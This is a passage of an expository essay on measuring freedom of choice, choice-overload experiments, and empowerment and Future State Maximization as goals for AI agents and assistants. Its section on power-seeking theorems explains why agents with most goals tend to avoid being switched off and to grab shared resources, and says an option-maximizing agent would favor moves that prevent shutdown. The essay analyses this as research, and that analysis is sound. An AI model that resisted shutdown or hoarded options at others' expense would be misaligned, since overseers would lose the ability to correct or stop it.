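In 1982 Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had proposed something in between. They counted an option as significant only if at least one reasonable person in Lena's position might prefer it to everything else in the set. If no reasonable person cares about the colour of a car, a red car adds nothing to a blue one. The train does add something, because some people would rather read than drive. Foster's *Notes on Effective Freedom* takes a similar approach. One set offers more freedom than another if, for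 every preference under consideration, it contains something better than anything in the other set. Whoever selects the preferences largely determines the result, because different selections can produce either the rule that only the best option matters or Pattanaik and Xu's rule that all options count equally.

Even with the preferences settled, the following three principles conflict:

- All single options offer the same freedom.
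- Adding a significant option increases freedom.
- Adding an insignificant one changes nothing.

If every reasonable person would rather walk than hop, adding walking to hopping increases freedom, so {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}. Adding hopping to walking changes nothing, so {walk, hop} ∼ {walk}. But if all single options offer equal freedom, then {walk} ∼ {hop}, and {walk, hop} would have to offer both more freedom than {hop} and the same amount. Jones and Sugden proved that no transitive ranking can satisfy all three principles in such a case. Sen's solution would be to give up the equality of single options, which means deciding which single options are better.

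Other economists tried to measure how varied the options are without asking what anyone prefers, and Van Hees reviews several of these attempts. Marlies Ahlert looked at how wide a range the options span, and Rosenbaum at the distance between the two most different ones. Van Hees objects that under these measures, people who may voice only the two extremes of a left-right scale of opinion have as much freedom of speech as people who may also voice everything in between. Pattanaik and Xu later grouped similar options together and counted the groups. This solves the problem of the two cars, but it ignores how different the groups are, so a blue train and a red bus would offer as much freedom as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

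Van Hees tried a rule under which a new option adds more freedom the further it is from the nearest option already in the set. This leads to a contradiction with only four options, such as trains at six, seven, eight and nine o'clock.

1. The six o'clock train alone offers as much freedom as the nine o'clock train alone.
2. Add the eight o'clock train to both. It is two hours from the six o'clock and one hour from the nine o'clock, so {6, 8} ≻ {8, 9}.
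3. Add the seven o'clock train to both. It is an hour from the nearest train in each set, so the set that was ahead stays ahead and {6, 7, 8} ≻ {7, 8, 9}.
4. Now start again and add the seven o'clock train before the eight o'clock. The same reasoning gives {7, 9} ≻ {6, 7} and then {7, 8, 9} ≻ {6, 7, 8}, the reverse of the previous result.

Measuring the distance to the furthest option leads to a similar contradiction. Van Hees mentions other theories of diversity that start from different assumptions and avoid the problem. But in any theory that uses distances, someone has to supply them. A train and a car differ in price, pollution and whether one can read on the way, and two cars may differ in colour. To say that the blue car is closer to the red car than to the train, we have to decide which of these differences matter, which depends on what people care about.

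Van Hees would reply that we need preferences only to say what freedom is worth, not how much of it somebody has. The distinction is defensible, but it doesn't help someone who wants a rule of conduct. An employer who asks which improvement to make gains little from learning that the cars offer more freedom but that this freedom is worth less. Schmidt adopts a compromise in which every additional option increases freedom of choice, and more valuable options increase it more. On this view a fiftieth brand of bottled water adds very little, and being able to afford a car adds a lot, partly because a car makes so many other things possible. This is hard to object to in any particular case, but the results depend mostly on the weights given to the options. A machine that used such weights would have to judge what people value, though a judgement about people in general would be enough. Empowerment,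 which roughly measures how many outcomes an agent can reliably bring about, also depends on which differences between outcomes its designer includes.

### Options that people are better off without

Gerald Dworkin, who published *Is More Choice Better than Less?* in 1982, challenged the assumption that more options can never hurt, according to *Dworkin on Choice*, a set of Pomona College course notes. The argument for that assumption is that people who don't want an additional option can ignore it, and people who do want it are better off.

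Some of Dworkin's reasons concern the burdens of choosing. As Schmidt recounts them, more options take more time and effort to compare, and they make people responsible for more. An example is a test during pregnancy for a hereditary disease. Before the test existed, having a child with the disease was bad luck. Once it exists, parents cannot avoid choosing whether to take it, and others may hold them responsible for either decision.

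Von Foerster and Dworkin agree that choices bring responsibility, but von Foerster saw this as a reason to increase them, while Dworkin counts it as a possible drawback. They may mean different things by responsibility, since a person can be answerable for something without being willing to answer for it. The parents have become answerable whether they like it or not, but it is much less certain that they also become more responsible people.

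Dworkin raised a related problem for the philosopher John Rawls, who held that each person should have the most extensive basic liberty compatible with the same liberty for others. According to Pomona College's notes, Dworkin pointed out that most people want less liberty than that and would like to restrict, for example, the liberty to pollute or to use drugs. Some want to limit only their neighbours, but others would accept the same limits themselves.

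An additional option can also change how other people behave. If voters could prove how they had voted, an employer or a landlord could threaten or bribe them. Where the ballot is secret and nobody may show a marked paper, the threat is pointless because nobody can check. Voters are safer without the option of proving how they voted. Refusing to use that option would not protect them, because the landlord would know they had it.

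People sometimes remove their own options because they expect to misuse them later. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Some gamblers ask casinos to turn them away.

Schmidt argues that some restrictions of this kind increase freedom of choice if we count options over a whole life. The option to smoke adds to what a person can do today, but smoking is addictive, kills up to half of all smokers and shortens life by around 10 to 15 years, so a person who never had the option might expect to have more options in total. The same argument applies to Ulysses, who would have had no options at all if he had died on the rocks. But an office worker who asks a colleague to hide the biscuits doesn't expect to gain options later. She just doesn't want to eat them. We could say that biscuits are not a viable alternative given her aims,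 as von Foerster's remark to Pangaro would allow. A machine that used this reasoning would have to decide whether to go by her aims in the morning or her aims in the afternoon, which may differ.

Dworkin's cases refute the maxim if "always" means every single act. They do not show that people in general have too many options, and Schmidt notes that Dworkin claimed only that more choice is sometimes not desirable. Schmidt himself thinks that rich liberal societies should go on expanding choice well beyond what their better-off citizens have now. He borrows the philosopher Ian Carter's comparison of options to money, which is useful even to people who do not yet know what they will want to buy. People tend to underestimate how much their tastes and values will change. This is probably the best general reason for keeping options, and it does not require them to be good for their own sake, a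 view that Gustafsson (2020) rejects in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*. But the burdens of choosing can outweigh this reason, so it matters how large they are.

### Jam, chocolates and 1.6 million shoppers

The best-known evidence comes from a study published in 2000 by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, who set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams in a California grocery shop. The large display attracted 60% of passers-by and the small one 40%, but 30% of those who stopped at the small display bought jam, compared with only 3% at the large one. Of every 100 passers-by, about 12 bought jam when the table had 6 kinds and about 2 when it had 24. Everyone who stopped received a coupon for a dollar off any jam of the brand, so the experiment varied what people saw and tasted more than what they could buy.

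Iyengar and Lepper found similar effects in two other experiments. In one, students who chose from 30 chocolates enjoyed choosing more than students who chose from six, but found it more difficult and frustrating. They also rated the chocolate they picked lower, at 5.5 on a seven-point scale against 6.3. When paid, 12% of them took a box of chocolates instead of money, compared with 48% of the students who chose from six. In the other experiment, students could write an essay on one of a list of topics. Of those given six topics, 74% handed in an essay, compared with 60% of those given 30.

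Other researchers have had trouble repeating these results. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) reports that Scheibehenne found no such effect with jam in an upmarket German supermarket, and that attempts to find it with chocolates and jelly beans also failed. It also combines 63 experimental conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants. The smaller sets averaged seven options and the larger ones 34. On average, the larger set had virtually no effect on people's satisfaction or on whether they chose anything. But the results varied a lot, and large sets did harm in some experiments and good in others.

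Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, tried to explain this variation, using 99 observations from 7,202 people. They identified four conditions that make a difference:

- how difficult the task is, for example because time is short
- how complex the options are to compare
- how unsure people are about what they like
- whether they have to choose or are only browsing

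Once they took these into account, they found a significant overload effect. The two analyses can be reconciled if large sets hurt people who don't know what they want and help people who do, because the average effect then depends on how many experiments of each kind psychologists ran. Many psychologists deliberately used unfamiliar products, since people who already have a favourite can look for it and ignore the rest.

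Misuraca and colleagues reviewed 49 articles on when choice overload occurs, and some of the findings suggest that designers can reduce it. People choosing between 24 mobile phones showed no overload when the phones carried well-known brand names, but did when the names were missing. Sorting a long list into groups also helped, even when the groups had uninformative labels such as "A" and "B".

*The choice overload effect in online recommender systems* (Long, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest experiment, on 1.6 million customers of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* explains that these customers had asked a seller about a product and then not bought anything within five minutes. An automatic message showed them that product again, either alone or with one, two or three similar ones. People were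 most likely to buy when they saw two products, and less likely when they saw three or four. Long and colleagues attribute 64% of the decline to people who did not click on any of the products, so most of the loss came before they had compared anything in detail. The decline was steeper for expensive products, and overload was less of a problem with clothes than with electronics.

This experiment was so large that it is hard to dismiss overload as an accident of small samples. But it measured purchases, which are what the retailer wants, and a customer who closed the message without buying anything may have been better off. Customers could also still buy Alibaba's other products. Like the jam experiment, this one is much better evidence about how many options to show people at once than about how many they should have.

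Studies that compare some choice with none are more favourable to choice. In one study that Misuraca and colleagues describe, students who could pick one of six puzzles were more motivated and did better than students whose puzzle the researchers picked. In another, nursing-home patients who could decide things like when to watch a film were in better physical and psychological health. *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* (2025) compared people offered one mental health exercise with people offered four or 16. Those offered four or 16 appeared more likely to do an exercise, and were more satisfied with their decision. These results don't imply that each further option helps as much as the second.

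Schmidt thinks we can learn little from experiments on choice overload about how much choice people should have over a lifetime. Most of them concern shopping and measure how people feel or act shortly afterwards, but a shopper who spends an afternoon finding the right cut of jeans can buy the same cut for years. He also argues that arranging options well adds to freedom of choice. Amazon sells around 75 million products in the United States, and a customer who had to click through them in no particular order would have far less choice than one with categories and a search box.

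A designer can therefore keep many options available and show only a few at a time, which avoids much of the trouble a long list causes. But somebody then has to decide which ones to show. In the Alibaba messages, the product the customer had asked about always came first, and the retailer's algorithm picked the others.

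## Measuring options, and machines that maximise their own

Counting options ignores how reliably a person can get the one they pick. Lena's train ticket gives her a second way to get to work, but if the train breaks down every other morning, it adds less than one full option. In 2005 three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire proposed a measure called empowerment, which takes reliability into account and counts actions with the same result as one. Other researchers built software agents that use this or a similar measure to keep their own options open, and in 2020 four of them presented such agents as following von Foerster's maxim.

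### Empowerment in bits

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one standard by which any animal or robot could tell better situations from worse. They thought that more sugar around a bacterium, a higher rank for a chimpanzee and more money for a person all open up more possibilities. Another of their examples was the board game Othello, where play improved once people discovered "mobility", the number of moves a player can make. But counting moves can mislead, because two moves may have the same result and one move may have several possible results.

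They therefore turned to Claude Shannon's theory of communication and treated the agent as if it were sending a message to itself. The agent performs a sequence of *n* actions, *A*, and then reads its sensor, *S*. The more the reading reveals about which sequence the agent performed, the more control the agent has over what it senses. Shannon's mutual information expresses this in bits:

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

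The sum runs over all sequences *a* and readings *s*. Here p(a) is the probability that the agent performs *a*, p(s|a) is the probability that it then reads *s*, and p(s) is the overall probability of reading *s*. The result depends on the agent's habits, since an agent that always does the same thing sends no message at all. Klyubin and colleagues wanted to know what the agent could do, so they took the highest value that any way of choosing actions would give:

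Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Suppose an agent presses one button and then looks at a panel of lamps.

- Four buttons light four different lamps. The lamp shows exactly which button the agent pressed, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
- Of four buttons, two light a red lamp and two light a green one. The lamp shows only which pair the button belonged to, so empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.
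- Two buttons each have their own lamp, but one press in ten lights the wrong lamp. An even choice between the buttons carries 1 bit. The lamp leaves a doubt of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits about which button it was, and empowerment is the remaining 0.53 bits.

Raising 2 to the power of the empowerment gives roughly the number of outcomes the agent can reliably bring about. For the two faulty buttons, this is about 1.4. If they misfired half the time, the choice of button would not change the odds of the lamp being on, so empowerment would be zero.

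The maximum in the definition matters when some buttons work better than others. If the agent has two reliable buttons and a third that lights either lamp at random, pressing all three equally often would send only 0.67 bits. The agent could send 1 bit by never pressing the third button, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Adding an option that is useless for control therefore does not lower empowerment.

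Chance doesn't add to empowerment either. A button that lights one of sixteen lamps at random produces variety, but its empowerment is zero because the agent's decisions don't affect which lamp lights. Von Foerster called choice, rather than chance, the opposite of necessity, so the measure fits his thinking well on this point. The logarithm also suits the better argument for his maxim, that a second real alternative matters far more for responsibility than a tenth. Going from one outcome to two adds 1 bit, while going from nine to ten adds about 0.15.

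### How far ahead to look, and what to notice

To calculate empowerment, one must first choose the number of steps *n*, called the horizon. Suppose a robot can enter either a hall or a passage. The hall has four doors, each of which leads to a small room with no other exit and locks behind the robot. The passage leads only to a lift serving sixteen floors. One step from the hall, the robot can be in any of four rooms (2 bits), but one step along the passage it can only be in the lift (0 bits). Over two steps, the hall still offers 2 bits, while the passage offers 4. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the hall if *n* is 1 and the passage if *n* is 2.

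A longer horizon isn't always better. On an endless grid where an agent can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring squares, it can reach 5 squares in one step, 13 in two and 25 in three. If it senses its exact position, the measure is 2.3, 3.7 and 4.6 bits. The number of action sequences rises much faster, to 125 after three steps, so the calculation soon takes a lot of computing power. If the horizon is long enough for the agent to get from anywhere to anywhere, every starting point scores the same, so the agent can't use the measure to choose between them.

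How the result is described matters at least as much. Klyubin and colleagues point out that turning a page with the left hand is the same as turning it with the right if one looks only at which page is open, but different if one also feels the hand move. They count only what the agent itself perceives. A neurosurgeon may know that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive any effect, this adds nothing to your empowerment.

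This solution is natural for an animal, because evolution has already supplied its senses, but a robot's designer chooses its sensors and so determines the result. If a robot that helps Lena records the colour of her car, the eleven cars give her log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits and the train ticket gives her 1 bit. If it records only the kind of vehicle, the cars give her 0 bits and the ticket still gives her 1. Information theory therefore doesn't remove the old difficulty of deciding how finely to divide options.

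Empowerment counts options whether or not they are useful. Klyubin and colleagues imagine animals living without any light, where eyes cost energy. Selection for empowerment would remove the eyes, since they register nothing that the animal does. But if the animal could produce a flash and see it, selection would keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not flashing did the animal any good. Von Foerster told Pangaro that he meant viable alternatives, which excludes many of the options that empowerment counts.

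Under the formula, the agent also commits to all *n* actions in advance. Suppose trains to York and Leeds leave from platforms 1 and 2, and the station assigns the platforms at random each morning. A traveller who has to pick a platform before seeing the departures board ends up in a random city and has an empowerment of 0 bits over destinations. One who reads the board first can reliably reach either city and has 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues accept that knowing more about one's surroundings can raise empowerment. Telling people where their actions lead may therefore increase their choices more than giving them additional actions.

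Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who invented empowerment, seem to have had modest ambitions for it as a guide to action. The title of their companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, attaches a condition that von Foerster's "always" lacks. An agent should prefer the position with more control when it has nothing better to go on, but it may have reason to give some control up when it does.

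### Balancing a pole without being told to

Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer reached a similar rule from physics. In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013) they considered all the paths that a system might follow from its present state *x* over a period τ. The entropy of these paths, S(x, τ), is high when many different paths are about equally likely. They then imagined a force that pushes the system towards states from which the entropy is higher:

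F = T ∇S(x, τ)

The gradient ∇S points in the direction where the entropy rises fastest, and the constant *T* sets the strength of the push. In their simulations, a particle in a box moved to the middle, where no wall cuts off its paths. Two other simulations produced behaviour that nobody had set as a goal. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and kept it balanced, because an upright pole can easily move to many other positions. A disc used a smaller disc to free a third from a tube too narrow for the first to enter.

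Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested a deep connection between intelligence and this kind of force. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied in the *New Yorker* that an ape offered a grape or a piece of cucumber takes the grape rather than waiting indefinitely to keep its options open. The physicist Hilbert Kappen objected that if time runs in discrete steps and random noise is the same everywhere, the entropy of the paths is the same from every state, so the force is zero. The force therefore depends heavily on how chance is modelled. Path entropy measures how widely possible futures spread, whatever the cause, whereas empowerment measures only the part that the agent controls.

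Sergio Hernández Cerezo and Guillem Durán Ballester turned the idea into a practical search method, which they published in 2018 as *Fractal AI*. A computer simulates many "walkers", copies of the agent that start from its present state and take random actions. Each walker gets a score that rises with the reward it has collected and with its distance from another walker picked at random. Low-scoring walkers tend to jump to the positions of higher-scoring ones, and then all the walkers continue taking random actions. This lets them gather in promising regions without all crowding into the same one. When the search ends, the agent takes the most common first action among the surviving walkers. The method did well on Atari video games, but there it also used the games' points, and only the distance term resembles an instruction to keep options open.

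### How Future State Maximization works

In 2019 Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner published *Intrinsically Motivated Collective Motion*, a study of simulated birds. Each bird sees the others as dark patches on a simple retina, and moves so as to maximise the number of different views it could have in the near future. The birds stayed together, aligned with each other and avoided collisions, although the program contained no rule requiring this. A bird that leaves the flock sees an empty sky whichever way it turns, so it has more possible views if it stays.

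Hornischer, Plakolb and colleagues (2020), in *Foresight Rather than Hindsight?*, grouped this work with empowerment and related principles under the name Future State Maximization. They held that von Foerster's maxim corresponds to it "almost literally". An agent using the method needs a model that predicts what its actions will do, and then proceeds as follows:

1. List the moves that are possible now.
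2. For each of these moves, release a number of simulated walkers that make it and then continue at random up to the horizon.
3. Count the different states that these walkers reach.
4. Make the move whose walkers reached the most.
5. Throw away the simulation and start again from the new state.

A corridor of nine squares shows the effect. The agent stands on square 2 and can step left, step right or stay. It looks four steps ahead, including the first, and releases enough walkers to find every square within reach. If it first steps left to square 1, the remaining three steps can take it to any of four squares, 1 to 4. Staying on square 2 leaves five squares within reach, and stepping right to square 3 leaves six, so the agent steps right. It then steps right again, because square 4 leaves seven. Squares 5 and 6 also leave seven, so the agent has no reason to leave these three squares and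 remains around the middle.

The corridor example doesn't show the difference between control and luck, but a fork can. On the left is a hall where the agent can choose any of four doors. On the right is a slide that drops it into one of sixteen cells at random. With enough walkers, the left branch yields four different states and the right branch sixteen, so an agent that simply counts states takes the slide. Empowerment is 2 bits for the hall and zero for the slide. The slide doesn't increase the agent's choices, because the agent can't influence which cell it lands in.

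One can correct for this by counting only the states the agent can bring about on purpose, but that brings the count much closer to empowerment. The two methods are not interchangeable. *The relationship of future state maximization and von Foerster's ethical imperative* (2020), a reply by researchers who know the empowerment literature, criticises the umbrella term for this sort of reason. It compares empowerment with the other principles grouped under that term, and uses existing work on empowerment to support some claims in the original article and contradict others.

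### A group, a swarm and a learner

In one of three demonstrations by Hornischer and his co-authors, leadership emerged in groups of agents that followed the method. Hornischer had already presented work with Margarete Boos on maximising options as a principle of human group behaviour. Their later article with several colleagues, *Modeling of Human Group Coordination* (2022), compared such agents with people in a game where players moved on a grid of hexagons and earned more if several of them reached the same goal. Agents that maximised their future room to move did better than agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) and behaved more like the human players. This is evidence that the principle can describe how people move in groups, but not that people ought to follow it.

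The demonstration with a swarm of underwater robots has the clearest practical use. In the lagoon of Venice, the oxygen in a patch of water sometimes falls so low that the animals there die. A swarm of robots could monitor this, but they may land in the wrong place, the patch may move, and underwater they can signal only to close neighbours. *CIMAX* (Hornischer, Varughese and colleagues, 2019) had described how such a swarm can agree on where to go without a leader. A robot sends out its reading, and its neighbours add theirs and pass the message on. Each robot calculates the variance of the readings in every message it receives, and prefers the direction from which messages have the highest average variance. The robots then exchange preferences, and each shifts its own by 10% towards every preference it receives, until they settle on a common direction.

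Such a swarm moves towards the boundary between different kinds of water, where its readings vary most. This is a good way to find a patch without oxygen, but the link to the number of choices is loose, because the robots maximise the variety of what they measure, not of what they could do next. Variance is also a crude measure of variety. If half the robots read 0 and half read 10, the variance is 25. If eleven robots read 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, it is only 10, although there are eleven different readings instead of two. Van Hees made the same complaint about measures of freedom based only on the extremes. Each robot also gives up its own preferred course for the swarm, so anyone applying the maxim would have to decide whether it applies to the robot or to the group.

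The remaining demonstration, headed "Learning to behave", drops the assumption that the agent already has a model. The agent acts at random and records how often each action takes it from one state to another, which lets it predict the results of its actions. Hornischer and colleagues write that the model "emerges as an eigenvalue", von Foerster's term for the stable result of repeatedly applying an operation to its own output. For example, repeatedly taking the square root of any positive number gives results closer and closer to 1. Nadin, in *Foresight AND Hindsight*, denies that the agent's model is an eigenvalue in this sense, because the relation between the number of random samples and the model is fixed from the start. He seems right about random sampling, where early results don't influence later ones. There would be a real loop if the agent used its growing model to decide where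 to go, because that would determine what it learned next.

### What the other researchers objected to

Nadin knew von Foerster and talked with him in California in 1999 about the sentence "the cause lies in the future". He finds nothing new in the Future State Maximization algorithm, which he compares to a chess program's search through possible moves. He adds that a computer picking the largest number from a list doesn't understand what the number means. His main objection is that nobody has proved, or could prove, that the algorithm corresponds to von Foerster's maxim. He argues that living things can't be described completely and that their choices keep multiplying in ways no list can capture, whereas a computer can only work through possibilities already in its model.

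Nobody can prove that a formal procedure captures an informal idea, so it is unreasonable to demand proof. Logicians can't prove that Turing's machines capture what people mean by "computable", but nearly all of them accept that they do, because every other serious definition has turned out to be equivalent and nobody has found a counterexample. The claim about the maxim does badly by the same standard, since the slide with sixteen random cells is one counterexample.

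Nadin's point about models is harder to answer. A walker can't enter a state the programmer left out. In von Foerster's story, the friend from Marrakesh thought both sides were right, a view of the quarrel that von Foerster hadn't considered. If finding a new view like this increases choices, an agent that searches a fixed model will never count the added choices.

Dodig-Crnkovic makes a related point using the Covid-19 pandemic, which was under way when she wrote. Epidemic simulations were useful because of their relation to the real outbreak, and an agent with complete freedom inside a simulation might still find no good answer to the problem outside it. Using the terms of von Foerster's fable, she assigns the algorithm to Metaphysics and the judging of choices to Dialogics. In her view, people revise their shared values as they see what their choices lead to, so a programmer couldn't fix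 those values once and then leave the machine to count options.

Hornischer and colleagues could reply that somebody has to specify every agent's states, and that people can discuss the specification for as long as they like. This is reasonable for a robot in a lagoon, where marine biologists can agree on what to measure. It is less convincing for choices between ways of living, because the people affected would want to keep arguing about the specification after the programmer had finished it.

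Rovenskaya and Strelkovskii propose a weaker claim, that there is a "computational overlap" between the method and the maxim. They connect both with robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to work acceptably under a range of conditions that nobody can predict exactly. "Overlap" is the better word because the maxim and the method both favour keeping an option open when closing it brings no benefit, but they differ over chance, the worth of the options, and whose options they are. Hornischer, Plakolb and colleagues (2020), in *Authors' Response FSX Models and Their Building Blocks*, reply that the comments made it necessary to clarify several definitions, and discuss the "compatibility" of the method with the maxim, which does not require one to be an interpretation of the other.

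### One key and two agents

An agent that maximises its future states counts only the states it could reach itself. This is the kind of solipsism that von Foerster was arguing against when he arrived at his 1973 maxim through "Reality = Community". However weak that argument is, its whole purpose was to reject the view of the man in the bowler hat, who thinks that only he is real.

Suppose the robot in the hallway can use the same four rooms as the woman in the wheelchair. This time a single key that opens all four doors hangs on a hook, and the robot gets there first. If it takes the key, it has 2 bits and she has none. If it leaves the key, she takes it, and she has 2 bits and the robot has none. A robot that follows Future State Maximization takes the key, because its calculation includes her only as something that may carry the key away.

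The simulated birds cooperate because each needs the others for a varied view, and no bird uses up a view by having it. They therefore don't show that selfish agents will cooperate over keys, money, land and most other things that give people options, since one agent's having these can leave others without. *Collective Effects of Heinz von Foerster's Ethical Imperative* (Herminghaus, 2020) considers Future State Maximization at several levels, and the level matters a great deal here. If the robot counted the states that it and the woman could reach together, it would have no reason either to keep the key or to hand it over, since the total would be the same either way.

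Von Foerster's late rewording, which addresses only himself, doesn't support the selfish reading, because it specifies who should act but not whose choices should increase. His hope that choices encourage responsibility doesn't support that reading either, because the purpose of giving the robot a key isn't to make it responsible for anything.

### Why many goals reward keeping options open

A machine may also keep its own options open without being designed to. Alexander Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli proved theorems to this effect in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They consider an agent that knows exactly how its surroundings work and has found the best possible policy for its reward, and ask what the best policies for different rewards have in common.

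Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off or enter a hall that leads to three rooms. It then stays permanently switched off or in one of the rooms, and its reward depends only on which of these four outcomes it reaches. If a goal makes being switched off the best outcome, swapping the value of that outcome with the value of any one room produces a goal for which entering the hall is best. Each goal that favours being switched off therefore has three counterparts that favour entering the hall. If all four outcomes are equally likely to be the most valuable, entering the hall is best for three quarters of all goals. An agent can therefore avoid being switched off without fearing it, because its goal is probably best met in one of the rooms.

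The general theorems extend this exchange argument. Where one action leads to a set of possible futures, and another leads to a set that contains a copy of the first and more besides, the second action is optimal for most rewards. "Most" here means at least half of the versions one gets by shuffling which states receive which values. Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state *s* as an average over possible rewards *R*:

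POWER(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward that the agent can expect from *s* onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The formula subtracts the reward for *s* itself because the agent is already there, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step. If the value of each condition is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the hall has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the best of three such values. Being switched off has a POWER of 1/2. Empowerment would rank the two in the same order, at 1.6 bits and 0, but unlike POWER it doesn't measure how well an agent could achieve its goals.

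These theorems give a reason to keep options open that has nothing to do with ethics. An agent with almost any aim, good or bad, does well to avoid being switched off and to keep the key. The choices it preserves are useful to it much as money is in Carter's comparison, but preserving them may harm other agents.

The theorems concern optimal policies, which real training seldom finds, and Turner himself has warned against using them to forecast what reinforcement learning will produce. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the requirement of optimality and showed that a similar tendency holds for many ways of making decisions, provided that changing a setting can redirect them towards different outcomes. But the result covers a majority of possible settings, which needn't include the ones developers choose. Developers don't pick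 goals at random, and they may look for the minority that make a machine accept being switched off.

The result also holds only for goals about what happens in the world. With two buttons and ten presses, 512 possible sequences begin with each button. Across goals that reward particular sequences of presses, neither button has an advantage, even if one of them disconnects everything else. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) tried to account for training in *Power-seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents*. They considered only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and found that in a new situation the agent would still probably avoid being switched off. Their result assumes that training is about equally likely to produce any of the goals that fit, which may well be false.

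In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds that rational agents with randomly chosen desires lean towards acts that leave them more choices later. But he finds no leaning towards some other behaviour that writers on AI risk have expected, such as acquiring resources, and he thinks his results give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. The leaning towards more choices may also be small in any particular case, since a strong desire for something else can outweigh it.

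All these qualifications concern machines whose designers chose their goals for other reasons, and which may or may not keep their options open as a side effect. They are less reassuring about an agent that runs Future State Maximization, because its designer has made the agent's own options the goal. Being switched off leaves such an agent with only one future state, so any move that prevents shutdown will score higher, unless the designer has left the switch out of the model.

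## Building an assistant that widens one person's options

The robot that took the key in the hallway counted only its own options. A designer can use the same method but have the robot count the options of the woman in the wheelchair instead. The robot then picks whichever of its own actions leaves her with the most control over what happens next. It doesn't need to know which room she wants. A robot that tries to infer her goal could guess wrong and leave her worse off than if it hadn't helped.

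### In place of Asimov's laws

An early proposal of this kind came from Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had imagined robots that must protect people, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani shared these aims but doubted that a robot could apply a word such as "harm", whose meaning people still dispute in court. They replaced each law with a quantity in bits:

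- Human empowerment is how much the person's actions can affect what the person later senses. It stands in for protection, because an injured or trapped person can do less.
- Human-to-robot transfer empowerment is how much the person's actions can affect what the robot later senses. It stands in for obedience, because it is high only if the robot stays within the person's influence, and it rises further if the robot reacts reliably.
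- Robot empowerment stands in for self-preservation, because a broken robot controls nothing.

Salge and Polani quote von Foerster's maxim, as "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices", in a paragraph on older ideas that resemble empowerment. They take it to mean that an agent is better off with many options open. They derive nothing from it, and their formulas come from earlier work on empowerment, which Polani helped invent. Their paper appeared three years before Hornischer and colleagues compared the maxim with an algorithm at length.

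In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way but cannot damage the robot. When the person is near the beam, the robot can raise the person's empowerment by standing in the beam so that the person can walk past. Blocking the beam makes no difference when the person is far away, and standing right next to the person lowers their empowerment because the robot is then in the way. The researchers had written no rule about lasers or about keeping clear of people.

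The three quantities can conflict. In another simulation, the robot shuts down when a person comes too close, so a robot that maximised only its own empowerment would keep away from people. Transfer empowerment is highest at about the shutdown distance, where the person can stop the robot by taking a step. The more control the person has over the robot's position, the less the robot has. Salge and Polani considered combining the three quantities in a weighted sum. They also conjectured that human empowerment alone might be enough if the robot looked far enough ahead, because a broken robot could no longer help anyone.

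Over a few steps, the measure favours letting people do what they like and misses restrictions whose benefits come later, such as environmental laws. Salge and Polani could not calculate that far ahead with their methods. They accepted this limit and did not offer their three quantities as a complete ethics for robots.

### Four doors, two destinations

In *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a training method and tried it with real users. They begin with a person standing in front of four doors that a robot operates. She wants door C, but a robot that infers her goal wrongly concludes that she wants B. A robot that tries to increase her empowerment opens both B and C, which gives her two destinations, or log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Opening the other two doors would still leave her with 1 bit, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same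 place as C.

The measure doesn't forbid opening A and D, but an assistant even slightly penalized for using time or power would leave them shut. That is sensible for door A but less clearly so for door D. If door C sometimes jams, opening D makes their shared destination easier to reach reliably, which raises empowerment. If the route through D is merely prettier, it counts only when the designer's description of the outcome includes the route.

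Du and colleagues also consider a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person past them or move them aside. Either may be right, depending on the circumstances, but their method favours moving the objects, so that the person can get to the end herself.

The robot learns by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

R = R_original + c × E_human

R_original covers whatever the designer wants regardless of the person's particular goal, such as avoiding collisions. E_human is the robot's estimate of the person's empowerment, and the weight *c* sets how much this counts. Calculating empowerment exactly takes too long when a person is waiting for the robot to react, so Du and colleagues also devised a cheap stand-in:

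1. Start from the present state.
2. Simulate several runs of random actions up to the horizon.
3. Record the state in which each run ends.
4. Calculate the variance of these final states, and use it in place of E_human.

Like a simple count of future states, the stand-in can fail to distinguish control from luck. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes noise is about the same everywhere and small compared with the effects of actions. The slide into random cells breaks both assumptions and would get a high score.

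### Moving blocks out of the way

Du and colleagues compared their method with goal inference on a simulated grid. A simulated person heads straight for a goal square, but blocks too heavy for the person to move are in the way. The robot can shift the blocks one square at a time and sees the person and the blocks, but not the goal. The goal-inferring robot gives each candidate square a probability and updates it whenever the person moves. The empowering robot simulates 1,000 runs and takes the logarithm of the number of different final states.

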